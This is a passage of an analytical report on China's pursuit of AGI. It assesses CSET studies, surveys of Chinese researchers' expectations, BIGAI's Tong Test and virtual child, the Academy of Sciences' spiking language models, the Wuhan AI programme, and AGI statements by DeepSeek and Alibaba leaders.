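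Researchers' own use of the term "AGI" would be better evidence of what they want. Even in the 2025 study, where CSET searched for AGI by name, only 3 of the 24 highlighted papers have the term in their titles. Two of these are from Zhu's group, and the third describes a computer chip that works with light. Most of the others probably mention AGI somewhere in the text, given how CSET found them, but a passing mention in an introduction is weak evidence that the research is aimed at AGI. One of the 24 is about adapting language models to particular domains, which is useful to companies whether or not AGI ever arrives.

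CSET's best reply is that it used the papers to check what Chinese institutions had already said in public, and never relied on the papers alone. Of the 20 organisations it had earlier identified as focused on AGI, 17 appear in the collection, with an average of 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all the Chinese institutions in it. This suggests that the organisations that talk about AGI also do relevant research. However, the difference is partly a product of the method, because CSET had searched for papers by scientists it already knew of and searched the websites of AI institutes.

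CSET also took the number of authors as a sign of widespread interest. It recorded 1,760 Chinese authors, but only 245 of them had more than one paper in the collection. A person with a single paper on transfer learning (using what a system learned in one task to help with another) may have no interest in AGI. One of the ten most frequent authors, Liu Jianwei, works on machine learning and pattern recognition at the China University of Petroleum, and we can't tell from those subjects alone whether he hopes to build an AGI. The 39 papers from BIGAI are a clearer case, because building AGI is the institute's stated purpose.

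The study is probably right that Beijing is the centre of this research, but its figure for Beijing's share is too high. CSET says that five Beijing institutions, led by Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, account for 587 papers, or 70% of the collection. It got 587 by adding up each institution's papers, so a paper with authors at two of them counts twice. Double counting must be substantial across the whole collection, because 370 Chinese institutions with an average of 3.9 papers each would make more than 1,400 papers, and the collection has only 850.

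CSET may also have missed a lot of relevant research. It noted that countries keep some strategic research secret and that it had no access to the full text of Chinese dissertations, whose titles suggested that a higher proportion of them might be relevant. The 2023 study also did not focus on language models, so it would hardly have picked up a company trying to reach AGI by training ever larger ones. CSET offered its spreadsheet and papers for inspection but conceded that outsiders could not reproduce the expert judgements behind the selection.

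### What Chinese researchers and students expect

Surveys can show whether people expect AGI, but not whether they are trying to build it. In 2020 Hannas and colleagues surveyed two groups of Chinese AI researchers, generalists and specialists in brain-inspired AI. Overall, 74% thought brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI, as did 83% of the specialists. The generalists split evenly between expecting AGI in five to ten years and expecting it later, while the specialists leaned towards more than ten years.

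*Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a larger survey, conducted from May to July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Zeng Yi, who researches brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and his colleague Kang Sun received 1,032 valid responses. About 29% came from AI researchers or developers, more than 76% of whom thought strong AI was achievable. Among all respondents, 77% thought people should develop it and 68% thought it would pose a risk to human existence. Zeng and Sun used "strong AI" to cover both AGI and superintelligence, so the answers don't distinguish between the two. They also shared the questionnaire through WeChat and friends, which may have attracted people already interested in the subject.

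The most popular date for strong AI was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun added up everyone who chose any date, including 2050 and "after 2120", and got 89%. The remaining 11% presumably answered "never". Zeng and Sun described the 89% so unclearly that Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, reported that around 90% expected strong AI only after 2120. Zeng and Sun used the figure to suggest that Chinese scholars expect strong AI later than foreign ones, but the share of people who chose any date doesn't show how soon they expect it.

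Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Half agreed that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, 33% disagreed and the rest were neutral or unsure. Corvino and Li compared this with an American poll in which 67% of adults thought it at least moderately likely. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since someone who thinks an outcome "moderately likely" might not agree that it will happen. The students also had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, which could have made some cautious, though this question is less sensitive than the ones about government regulation.

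None of these samples represents the Chinese public, and neither does the sample in *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), a poll by CLAI and CAIEG, two research centres that Zeng directs. Of its 566 respondents, 92% already knew about giant AI models. According to Corvino and Li, 27% supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

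International surveys of AI researchers suggest that people educated in China expect advanced AI sooner than people educated in the United States. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 researchers in 2016 who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a higher standard than AGI. The median estimate for a 50% chance of this was 28 years among those who had been undergraduates in China and 76 years among those who had been undergraduates in the United States. Because respondents were grouped by where they had studied, the Chinese group could include a Tsinghua graduate working at Google in California, so the results don't specifically represent laboratories in China.

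The wording of the question affected the forecasts even more than the country did. Researchers educated in Asia gave a median of 30 years for machines to outperform people at all tasks. Other respondents from the same region were asked about nearly the same event, machines being able to take over all jobs, and gave a median of 104 years. That 74-year difference is larger than the 48-year gap between China and the United States.

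The regional gap seemed smaller in a bigger survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at all tasks 11 years earlier than everyone else did. They also gave a higher median probability of human extinction from AI, 10% against 5% for researchers educated in Europe or North America. The figures for Asia cover China's neighbours as well as China. The forecast for all respondents had moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year, so answers from 2016 or 2021 are a poor guide to what Chinese researchers think in 2026. Such surveys may also attract too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

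In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a professor from China recalled raising the idea of an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and finding that people thought it impossible or years away. The professor also described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented". Several European researchers reported similar doubts in their own countries. The interviewers call these international comparisons speculative because they had so little data, and reactions on Weibo do not measure opinion in Chinese laboratories. A researcher could also doubt an intelligence explosion but still believe in AGI, expecting human-level AI within a few years and only steady progress after that.

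## How are China's state institutes trying to build AGI?

China's state-backed AGI institutes believe that a system cannot become generally intelligent just by learning to predict text, but they disagree about what is missing. BIGAI thinks it is values and an understanding of cause and effect, so it has built a virtual child that is supposed to act on its own preferences. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences use the brain as a model and are building networks whose neurons fire in pulses. Both groups also take part in a programme in Wuhan that puts AI into local industry and runs a computer simulation of a society.

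### The case against relying on language models

Zhu Songchun of BIGAI makes the most sweeping criticism. He compares the progress of China's large models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He thinks companies that keep adding parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, will make progress but never reach the goal. CSET, which collected the opinions of leading Chinese scientists, quotes him as saying that large models have no cognitive architecture (separate parts for jobs such as memory, perception and planning) and cannot reason about causes or mathematics. He also objects that nobody can interpret what happens inside them.

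Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory separate from BIGAI, is a milder critic of language models. He expects them to keep improving as companies add data and computing power. Like Zheng Nanning, he objects that they learn from a fixed set of data, a process he calls "static emergence based on big data". Huang thinks AGI will need a combination of language models, embodied systems that learn by acting, and brain-inspired AI.

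Xu Bo, who directs the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and Pu Muming, who directs its centre for brain science, base their approach to AGI on biology. Engineers enlarge an artificial network by adding more neurons, layers and connections, whereas a brain has many types of neuron, selective wiring and specialised regions. Xu and Pu also want to improve or replace backpropagation, the standard training method, which needs a great deal of computing. It works backwards from each error to adjust connections throughout the network. Brains seem to learn more locally. For example, a connection may strengthen when one neuron fires just before another. Xu and Pu also think that interacting with an environment would help language models develop towards AGI.

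Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, also raises the problem of catastrophic forgetting. If engineers train a network to translate French and then train it only on chess, it may lose much of its ability to translate, because the new training changes the connections that stored the old skill.

### How the criticisms have aged

These scientists spoke before 2025, and language-model systems have improved a great deal since. Zhu's point about mathematics has held up least well. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Its models found the proof, and OpenAI also published a version that a computer can check line by line.

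As late as January 2025, CSET said there was "no theoretical basis" for expecting reasoning to emerge as models got better at predicting the next word. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had already given a reason to expect it when he called prediction "a pretty plausible theory of how the brain is learning". Later developments have supported Hinton's view, but they do not quite refute Zhu's exact claim, which was that enlarging existing models would not produce AGI. Companies also rewarded models for correct answers, gave them tools and let them reason at length before replying.

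ARC-AGI-3 is a fair test of reasoning about causes. It is a set of small interactive worlds whose rules a player has to discover by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every world and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% under standard conditions and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

The criticism about the physical world has held up better. *TongSIM* (2025) presents an open-source simulator with 115 interactive indoor scenes and large outdoor city areas, and tests agents on navigation, cooperation, moving politely among people, and basic and advanced housework. Agents that ran on language models that also process images did well on particular tasks but had "significant deficiencies" in long-range planning, complex spatial reasoning and respect for social norms. The agents date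 from December 2025, so the results may understate what the best systems could do a year later.

Energy use is also a fair complaint, but only about cost. According to *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026), whose contributors include BAAI's Brain-Inspired Models Group, the human brain needs less than 20 watts. A single high-end AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 can draw about 700 watts. But a machine that could do a scientist's job would still be an AGI even if it used as much electricity as a village.

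Forgetting remains a weakness, although engineers can work around it. They can mix old examples into new training, or put new information into the model's context, the text it can consult while answering. Anthropic made contexts of a million tokens (words or parts of words) generally available in 2026. But the model does not learn from its context, and it loses the information when the conversation ends. Retraining still damages existing skills. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) changed the design of an existing language model and trained it on general text. The model became much worse at following instructions until they taught it that skill again.

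CSET thinks China's variety of approaches could give it an advantage over an American "monoculture" of language models, and draws a parallel with solar panels. The Chinese government backed them early, and China now makes at least 75% of the world's supply. The parallel is weak because solar panels already worked when China invested in them and mainly needed to become cheaper, while nobody has shown that a brain-inspired or embodied system can become generally intelligent. A better argument for variety is that if language models stall short of AGI, a country with other programmes can fall back on them, even if each one is unlikely to succeed.

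### BIGAI's plan: small data, big tasks

Zhu helped to develop the approach he now attacks. In *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of a talk for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, he describes pioneering "large data for small tasks" at Harvard, Brown and UCLA from the early 1990s. Since 2010 he has argued for "small data for large tasks". Language models take the first approach, training on trillions of words to do one simple task, predicting the next word. A toddler who has seen a few spilt cups, by contrast, knows roughly what liquids do and can use that knowledge in the kitchen, the bath and the garden.

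Zhu moved from UCLA to Beijing in 2020 and founded BIGAI that September. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) says his earlier research received American defence grants, and cites a *Newsweek* report that put his American government funding at $30 million. It gives no budget or staff number for BIGAI.

Zhu's group gives the fullest account of the plan. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AGI start from a value rather than an instruction. In one example, a monkey's hunger gives it the task of getting a banana. The monkey then uses its knowledge of cause and effect to rule out some plans. It cannot jump two metres, so it has to climb the tree. A household robot designed this way would start from a preference for tidiness, notice a messy table, give itself the job of clearing it, and work out which objects it could stack without making them fall.

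Peng and colleagues want these values, such as a preference for cooperation over competition, to stay the same across tasks. The rewards that engineers already use to train AI usually apply to one task, such as points in a game. The researchers arrange the values in five levels, from survival needs up to the good of the group. Developers could write some values in by hand, such as a high value on human safety, and the system could learn others from people's reactions. As a further safeguard, the researchers call for systems independent of the AGI to restrict which tasks it can set itself and what it can do.

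Hannas and colleagues believe the values built into an AGI would be the Communist Party's, and that developers build them in partly to protect the Party's priorities. Peng and colleagues take their levels from psychology, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs, and say an AGI should follow the values of human society "rather than the values of specific individuals or organizations". The American reading is a reasonable inference from China's political system. Zhu himself says large models need to understand human values before anyone can safely use them in important parts of the economy. A state customer would surely not buy a system whose values the Party opposed, though the method would work equally well with other values.

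BIGAI's prototype is Tong Tong, a virtual girl the institute showed at an exhibition in Beijing, according to the South China Morning Post's *World's first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist*. The institute trained her with its own operating system, TongOS2.0, and programming language, TongPL2.0. China Daily reported that this gave her active vision, comprehension and communication, and that she might later help in smart homes. Zhu told the newspaper that she had the "complete mindset and value system" of a child of three or four.

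### A task from the Tong Test

Zhu's group designed the Tong Test to measure such systems. "Tong" is the first syllable of *tongyong*, "general". In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a human in conversation. Peng and colleagues think this depends too much on the judge, gives only a pass or a fail, and tests only language. They would put the agent in a simulated world with objects and people. It would have to show that it meets Zhu's requirements for any general AI by handling unlimited tasks, choosing its own tasks, and acting on values, which in this test must match human ones. It would also have to understand cause and effect and have a body, physical or virtual.

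They write a task as T = (φ_initial, φ_target), a set of possible starting states and a set of acceptable finishing states. Each set contains every state *s* of the world in which certain features have the required values:

φ = {s | fᵢ(s) = tᵢ, i = 1, 2, …, k}

Here fᵢ is a feature, such as the distance between two objects, tᵢ is the value it should have, and *k* is the number of features that matter. The definition uses sets because a simulated home is rarely in exactly the same state twice, and details such as the angle of a cushion should not affect whether the kitchen counts as clean.

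One of the group's scenes has a hundred-dollar bill on the floor near a spilled cup of coffee. Four features would be enough to turn it into a task:

| Feature | Start | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| Where the bill is | Floor | Table |
| Whether the bill is dry | Dry | Dry |
| Coffee on the floor | Yes | No |
| Where the owner thinks the bill is | In her wallet | On the table |

The agent receives no instructions. It has to notice the problem, care about it, and treat the bill as property rather than litter. It also needs to know that liquid spreads, because if it mops first the bill may get wet. The last row belongs to what the group calls the social state space, which consists of what each person or agent believes about the physical world. If the agent cleaned up perfectly but let the owner go on thinking the money was in her wallet, it would not have finished. A chatbot could probably recommend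 all these steps if someone described the scene to it, but the Tong Test would show whether an agent takes them without prompting.

The group's argument for unlimited tasks is less convincing than its example. They reason that if 100 tasks do not make a system general, 101 would not either, so an AGI must be able to do infinitely many. By the same reasoning, a heap of sand would need infinitely many grains, when in fact the boundary between a heap and a few grains is just vague. No examiner can set infinitely many tasks, but a good test can generate tasks that the agent's designers did not foresee.

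The requirement for a body is also open to dispute. Peng and colleagues justify it mainly on the grounds that AGI is meant to serve people in daily life and industry. A system without a body that could do every desk job as well as a person would meet the usual definition of AGI but not theirs.

BIGAI tested Tong Tong against its own rating standard and the Tong Test, and concluded that she behaves like a child of three or four, according to Beijing Municipal Government (2024). Zhu's abstract for ICLR makes the same comparison. Because BIGAI designed both Tong Tong and the test, the result needs independent confirmation. Age is also a coarse measure. A real four-year-old can explore an unfamiliar house and learn a new game in minutes, but we can't tell from the reported age whether Tong Tong could do either.

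It also does not show how Tong Tong compares with the leading language models, which are far better than any child at mathematics and programming but might do badly with the coffee and the money. Somebody would need to test Tong Tong and the best language-model agents on the same unfamiliar tasks to settle the argument between Zhu and his critics.

### How a spiking neuron works

The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has a different idea of what to copy from people. A biological neuron collects electrical input until its voltage crosses a threshold, and then fires a short pulse, or spike. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give the usual simplified model, the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron. In one common version its voltage changes like this:

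v(t+1) = λ·v(t) − θ·s(t) + x(t+1)

where s(t) = 1 if v(t) ≥ θ, and s(t) = 0 otherwise

The voltage is *v*, the new input is *x* and the threshold is θ. The leak is λ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the share of the voltage left after each step. When the neuron fires, *s* becomes 1 and the threshold comes off the voltage. Suppose λ is 0.8, θ is 1, the neuron starts at zero, and every input is 0.5:

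| Step | Carried over from the last step | Voltage after new input | Spike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.90 | No |
| 3 | 0.72 | 1.22 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.98 − 1 = −0.02 | 0.48 | No |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.88 | No |
| 6 | 0.70 | 1.20 | Yes |

The neuron settles into firing on every third step. If each input were only 0.1, the voltage would level off at 0.5 and the neuron would never fire.

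A unit in an ordinary language model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number such as 0.37, even when the input hardly matters. It has no voltage to carry over from one step to the next. A spiking neuron either sends a spike or sends nothing, so the next neuron only has to add a weight or do nothing. In principle this saves a lot of energy, but only on neuromorphic chips, which stay idle until a spike arrives. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run nearly all large models work to a fixed clock and cannot fully exploit the periods without spikes.

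Zeng Yi, who also warns about the dangers of superintelligence, leads a laboratory at the institute that is building an AGI platform out of spiking networks. CSET quotes his team as saying that AI can be truly meaningful and beneficial "only by mirroring the structure of the human brain" and the workings of natural evolution. Two of the laboratory's 2023 papers take this approach. One is about evolving the circuits of a spiking network. The other uses a spiking network with a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe or intend, to help artificial agents cooperate and compete. Both papers concern particular abilities rather than a general system that could be compared with a leading language model.

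BAAI is also among the main institutions working on brain emulation, which is one of Huang's three routes to AGI.

### Spiking language models

The Institute of Automation has also tried to combine spikes with language models in its SpikingBrain project, which Xu Bo supervised with his colleague Guoqi Li. For the first version, in September 2025, Pan and colleagues modified Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B.

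The more important change was to attention, which a language model uses to relate each word to earlier ones. Standard attention compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the work. In the smaller SpikingBrain model, some layers process only the most recent words, while others keep a fixed-size running summary. This is much faster for long texts but loses detail. The team then trained the altered model on about 150 billion tokens, around 2% of what they say a comparable model needs when trained from scratch.

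The other change was to turn the model's internal numbers into spikes. The team simplified the neuron by removing the leak and calculating each spike count in one step, dividing the value by a threshold and rounding to the nearest whole number. The threshold is the average size of the values, ignoring signs, divided by a constant, *k*. For example, the values 0.2, −0.5, 1.1 and 2.2 have an average size of 1.0, so if *k* is 2 the threshold is 0.5. The values become 0, −1, 2 and 4 spikes. A neuromorphic chip could send the 4 in binary, as 100, which takes one spike in three time slots, and would do nothing for the 0.

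On a GPU, then, a spiking neuron of this kind just rounds numbers, as engineers already do in ordinary language models to save memory and time. The paper on the second version correctly describes whole numbers and spikes as mathematically equivalent, but this equivalence makes the models less brain-like than their name suggests.

That version appeared in April 2026. Pan and colleagues converted another small Alibaba model, Qwen3-4B, and compared the result with the original. The scores below are percentages. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, and the scores for it come from the versions that reason step by step, including the best SpikingBrain version.

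| Test | SpikingBrain2.0-5B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.1 | 72.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| MATH | 52.3 | 72.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3 | 73.3 |

The conversion kept most of the knowledge but lost much of the ability to solve hard problems. The team blames the AIME gap on a shortage of difficult training examples, which may be right, since some extra training on mathematics raised the 2025 score from 23.3 to 43.3. Even so, the converted model was compared with one small enough to run on a good laptop, and the leading language models of 2026 are far more capable.

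The first version had a similar drop in performance. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.8 on MMLU, against 74.2 for the Alibaba model it came from. A larger model with 76 billion parameters, of which it uses 12 billion at a time, scored 73.6, still slightly below the Alibaba model.

SpikingBrain does much better on speed. The 2026 model produces its first word ten times sooner than Qwen3-4B when given a text of four million tokens. At 128,000 tokens, which is still longer than most novels, the total time falls by less than a third. These gains come from the new attention mechanism, not from the spikes.

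The estimated energy savings depend heavily on how they are calculated. In 2025 Pan and colleagues estimated that spikes would cut the energy for each basic arithmetic step by 97.7% compared with the 16-bit numbers common in language models, and by 85.2% compared with 8-bit numbers. They multiplied the average number of spikes, 1.13, by the energy of one small addition, 0.03 picojoules, and got about 0.034 picojoules, against 1.5 for a 16-bit step. They said this assumed ideal hardware. For the 2026 model, the team designed a circuit and simulated it with real inputs. In the simulation it used 317 milliwatts, against 593 for an ordinary 8-bit circuit, a saving of about 47%. That would still be valuable, especially in phones and robots, but it is far less than the earlier estimate of 85.2%, and nobody has yet made the chip.

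The project is small. Each of the two papers has 19 authors. The first paper's acknowledgements list an Academy programme for young scientists, the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the city of Beijing and a neuromorphic computing company in Shanghai. Converting the 2026 models, one for text and one that also handles images, took fewer than 7,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost less than $14,000.

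Because China is under American export controls, the most useful result for Chinese policy may be about chips rather than brains. The team trained the 2025 models on hundreds of chips from MetaX, a Chinese company, and one run continued for more than two weeks without interruption. The chips achieved 23.4% of their theoretical speed, close to the 25.8% that the team measured on Nvidia's A800.

SpikingBrain is a limited test of Xu and Pu's ideas about AGI. They wanted more varied neurons and an alternative to backpropagation, but SpikingBrain's neurons are simpler than the textbook kind, and the team trained the models with backpropagation. Nearly all of the models' knowledge came from Alibaba's original training on trillions of words. SpikingBrain shows that brain-inspired engineering can make a language model more efficient to run, but the claim that it offers a separate route to AGI remains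 untested.

### The Wuhan programme

The two Beijing groups are trying to use their work on a large scale in the inland city of Wuhan. Hannas and colleagues give the main English-language account of this, drawing on Chinese news reports, institute websites and official notices.

The programme has two parts. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and Wuhan's East Lake High-tech Development Zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" that would bring AI into local industry, science and commerce. A new institute, Wuhan AI Research, followed in December, with plans for a team of 200. In November 2022 Peking University led the creation of a second institute in the same zone to build a "large-scale social simulator". Wu Zhiqiang, a former professor of electrical engineering in Ohio, runs it, and Zhu Songchun is its chief scientist.

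On the industrial side, the Wuhan AI Computing Center reportedly served 300 companies by September 2024 and had helped develop more than 200 applications. It also hosts Zidong Taichu, a large model for text, images and other data that the Institute of Automation, Huawei and Wuhan AI Research developed together. Its developers say the third version has 100 billion parameters and reasons in a way that is closer to human thinking. The second claim is vague, and the American report gives no test scores for comparing the model with leading ones.

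The centre is not especially large. Its capacity in September 2024 was 400 petaflops, or 400 quadrillion calculations a second. An Nvidia H100 chip delivers about one petaflop at the precision common in AI training, so the centre was equivalent to roughly 400 H100s if its figure uses the same precision. Officials projected that the whole city would have 30 exaflops in 2025, 75 times as much, but that total covers several centres with different owners and uses.

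Zidong Taichu is a large model trained on data, which also complicates the idea that Wuhan is an alternative to American methods. Hannas and colleagues think it differs because its developers aim to make AI "evolvable" in "open and complex environments", where it would keep learning from use. But this is a goal, and companies everywhere also want their models to learn from customers.

Zhu's social simulator is closer to his theory. It is meant to predict the effects of policy changes by combining a three-dimensional virtual world of artificial people, who have needs, emotions and values, with data on real individuals, groups and public services. For example, if a city wanted to close a bridge for repairs, officials could compare closing it in July with closing it in October by simulating how thousands of commuters might choose new routes, change their working hours or complain online. Zhu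 also argues that the simulator would allow repeated experiments in social science, which researchers can seldom carry out on a real city.

The public statements mix what exists with what the developers hope for:

| Statement | Status by spring 2025 |
|---|---|
| The AI computing centre serves 300 companies | In operation, according to local authorities |
| Zidong Taichu 3.0 has 100 billion parameters | Released; the figure is the developers' own |
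| The social simulator exists | Version 1.0 announced in October 2024 |
| It can model a society of millions | Described by a BIGAI laboratory head in March 2025, without published validation |
| It will help to manage megacities and monitor population flows | Intended use |
| Wuhan's AI will serve the whole country | Stated aim of Wuhan AI Research |
| AGI will emerge as the system learns from the city | Hypothesis |

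Hannas and colleagues sometimes overstate how much of this has already happened. Their summary says the participants are "deploying" a simulator that extends AI to "all aspects of daily life", but their detailed account describes most of the uses in the future tense. They also treat a January 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation as confirmation that the state backs the simulator, but the passages they quote call for realistic simulations with many agents and do not mention Wuhan. The passages show that the foundation wants this kind of research, which helps Zhu, but they don't show that it has decided to adopt his system.

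A February 2025 paper by 16 researchers at Tsinghua University describes a virtual society they built for social experiments, including one on how inflammatory messages spread. Hannas and colleagues take the paper as a sign that Wuhan is the forerunner of a national effort, but it could equally be the work of academics studying a popular subject. Hannas and colleagues' concern about surveillance has a firmer basis, since Zhu himself lists "early warning" and monitoring population flow among the simulator's purposes. He plays down any connection with the "city brain" systems that Chinese cities already use for public security.

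The link from the simulator to AGI is the weakest part of the plan. The developers hope that an AI will become more general as it learns from the whole range of human activity, and that better AI will then improve the services from which it learns. But virtual people can only do what their design or training data allows. If simulated commuters never share a boat across the river, the AI will not learn that real commuters might. To show that the method works, the institute would have to publish predictions about Wuhan, compare them with what residents then did, and test whether the AI had become better at tasks outside the simulation.

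## Which Chinese companies are pursuing AGI or superintelligence?

Leaders of at least five Chinese companies have said their companies are working towards AGI or superintelligence: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Moonshot AI and MiniMax. These companies are building on language models, although Zhu Songchun and other scientists at the state institutes doubt that such models can lead to AGI or superintelligence. DeepSeek has the best record of putting the goal ahead of quick profit. Alibaba is spending more, but mostly on data centres that it could rent out even if AGI were never achieved.

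Most of the statements below come from ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translated interview with DeepSeek's founder, and from a ChinaTalk essay published in early 2025. The section includes Baidu's chief executive for contrast.

| Company | Leader | Date | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | July 2024 | "Our destination is AGI" |
| Zhipu | Tang Jie | By early 2025 | The company needs to "plan for AGI based on large models" |
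| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin | By early 2025 | AGI is "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years" |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | By early 2025 | The road to AGI is like the Long March |
| Baidu | Robin Li | By early 2025 | Today's most powerful AI "is far from AGI" |
| Alibaba | Wu Yongming | September 2025 | AGI is a certainty and ASI is the ultimate goal |

Statements like these are easy to make. Better evidence of commitment would be an action that a company with no interest in AGI would not have taken.

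### DeepSeek

Liang made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer. A business partner quoted by Fortune (2025) recalled that Liang wanted a cluster of 10,000 chips to train his own models but could not explain why, except to say that it would change the game. In his first interview about DeepSeek, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), Liang said AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could attempt next.

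In July 2024 he said AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come "in our lifetimes". DeepSeek had no agreed roadmap, he said, but it had made three bets:

- Mathematics and code. Liang compared them to the board game Go, because a computer can check whether an answer is right. A model can therefore practise on its own and learn from the results.
- Multimodality (images and sound as well as text). Liang thought that AGI might require contact with the real human world.
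- Natural language itself.

The first bet, on mathematics and programming, has been the most successful. AI has since made some of its most striking advances in these fields, although American laboratories produced the most famous proofs of 2026.

DeepSeek's conduct at the time fitted what Liang was saying. Of China's seven leading large-model start-ups, it was the only one without consumer applications, and it had taken no outside investment. Any researcher could use its training chips without asking permission. A team spent months developing one young employee's idea for a new form of attention, which cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. Liang said that a company that only wanted to build applications could reasonably have copied the design of Llama, Meta's free model, as most Chinese companies were doing.

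That research also allowed DeepSeek to charge 1 yuan per million tokens and still make a small profit, and ByteDance, Alibaba and others had to cut their prices. A company that cared only about selling cheap AI might have welcomed the same results, but it probably wouldn't have risked months on an idea that most of the industry expected to fail.

By 2026 DeepSeek had started to look more like its competitors. In May Liang spent four hours online with potential investors, and a purported transcript later circulated. Momentum Works, which translated parts of it, noted that Liang had not confirmed it. In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek, unlike AT&T's Bell Labs research laboratory, has to make money because "the government won't give me a single cent". He expects a few hundred million dollars of revenue from business customers in 2026, and thinks DeepSeek could survive by selling access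 to its models if technical progress stopped.

Liang also thinks AGI depends on continual learning, the ability to go on learning after training, but admits that nobody has found a method that works. This is the research furthest from a product, but he says it needs few chips and no full-time staff, and compares it to a lucky dip. A purely commercial company could therefore afford it too, which makes it weaker evidence of commitment to AGI than it sounds. Data labelling is more ordinary work but costs more. According to the transcript, about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were doing it, because high-quality examples cost as much in China as in the United States.

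*How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) also reported that Liang repeatedly told investors he remained committed to AGI. This account deserves less weight than the 2024 interview.

In 2024 DeepSeek had no plans to raise money, so Liang had little to gain from investors by talking about AGI, although he said that hard problems attract talented staff. He had more to gain in 2026, when he was asking for 50 billion yuan. In his favour, the transcript includes statements that could discourage investors, such as his belief that model companies will never earn very high profits.

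Liang also supplied about 40% of that first round from his own money, by Momentum Works' account. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, reported that the round closed in June. A second followed in the autumn. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, DeepSeek first sought 50 billion yuan and reportedly raised about 105.5 billion, at a valuation of some 615.5 billion (roughly $92 billion). State capital reportedly supplied 27%, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes some of the investors as among the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. Liang kept control by owning 99% of the firm that manages the new investors' partnership, and as long as he has it, his beliefs about AGI matter more than theirs.

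刘 also relays market reports that DeepSeek plans to file a prospectus at the end of 2026 and list its shares in 2027. A prospectus is useful for its figures on revenue, research spending and planned use of the money raised, because securities law punishes false figures. A stated goal of achieving AGI carries no such legal risk if the company gives no date for it.

### Alibaba

In early 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, gave a commercial reason for wanting AGI. ChinaTalk quotes him as saying that AGI would be able to do more than 80% of what people can do and that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so achieving AGI would create the world's largest industry.

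Wu went further that September at Apsara, the annual conference of Alibaba's cloud business. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* has a full translation of his speech, in which he describes three stages to superintelligence. In the first, AI learns from human writing. In the second, which he thought had already begun, it uses tools and acts for people. In the third, it improves itself and surpasses humans. Wu thinks this last stage will need raw data from the physical world, because AI now learns mostly from human summaries. For example, customer surveys alone give a carmaker's AI much less information than all the data from the cars themselves.

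afraw (2025), in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, a newsletter account by someone who watched the speech, called it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously evangelised superintelligence. It was also a sales pitch. Wu predicted that the world would have room for only five or six "super AI clouds", said that tokens would be the electricity of the future, and presented Alibaba as a company that could supply them. The Jamestown Foundation sees Alibaba's plans as following national directives, but the reasons Wu gave were about customers and market share.

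Wu's terms have also changed. In September 2025 he described AGI as inevitable but still to come. Six weeks later he called the second of his three stages AGI and said the industry was entering it, according to *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025). By September 2026 he was talking about "machine intelligence", and Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* reports his forecast that machines will eventually do 99.9% of cognitive work. The article gives no date for the forecast to come true.

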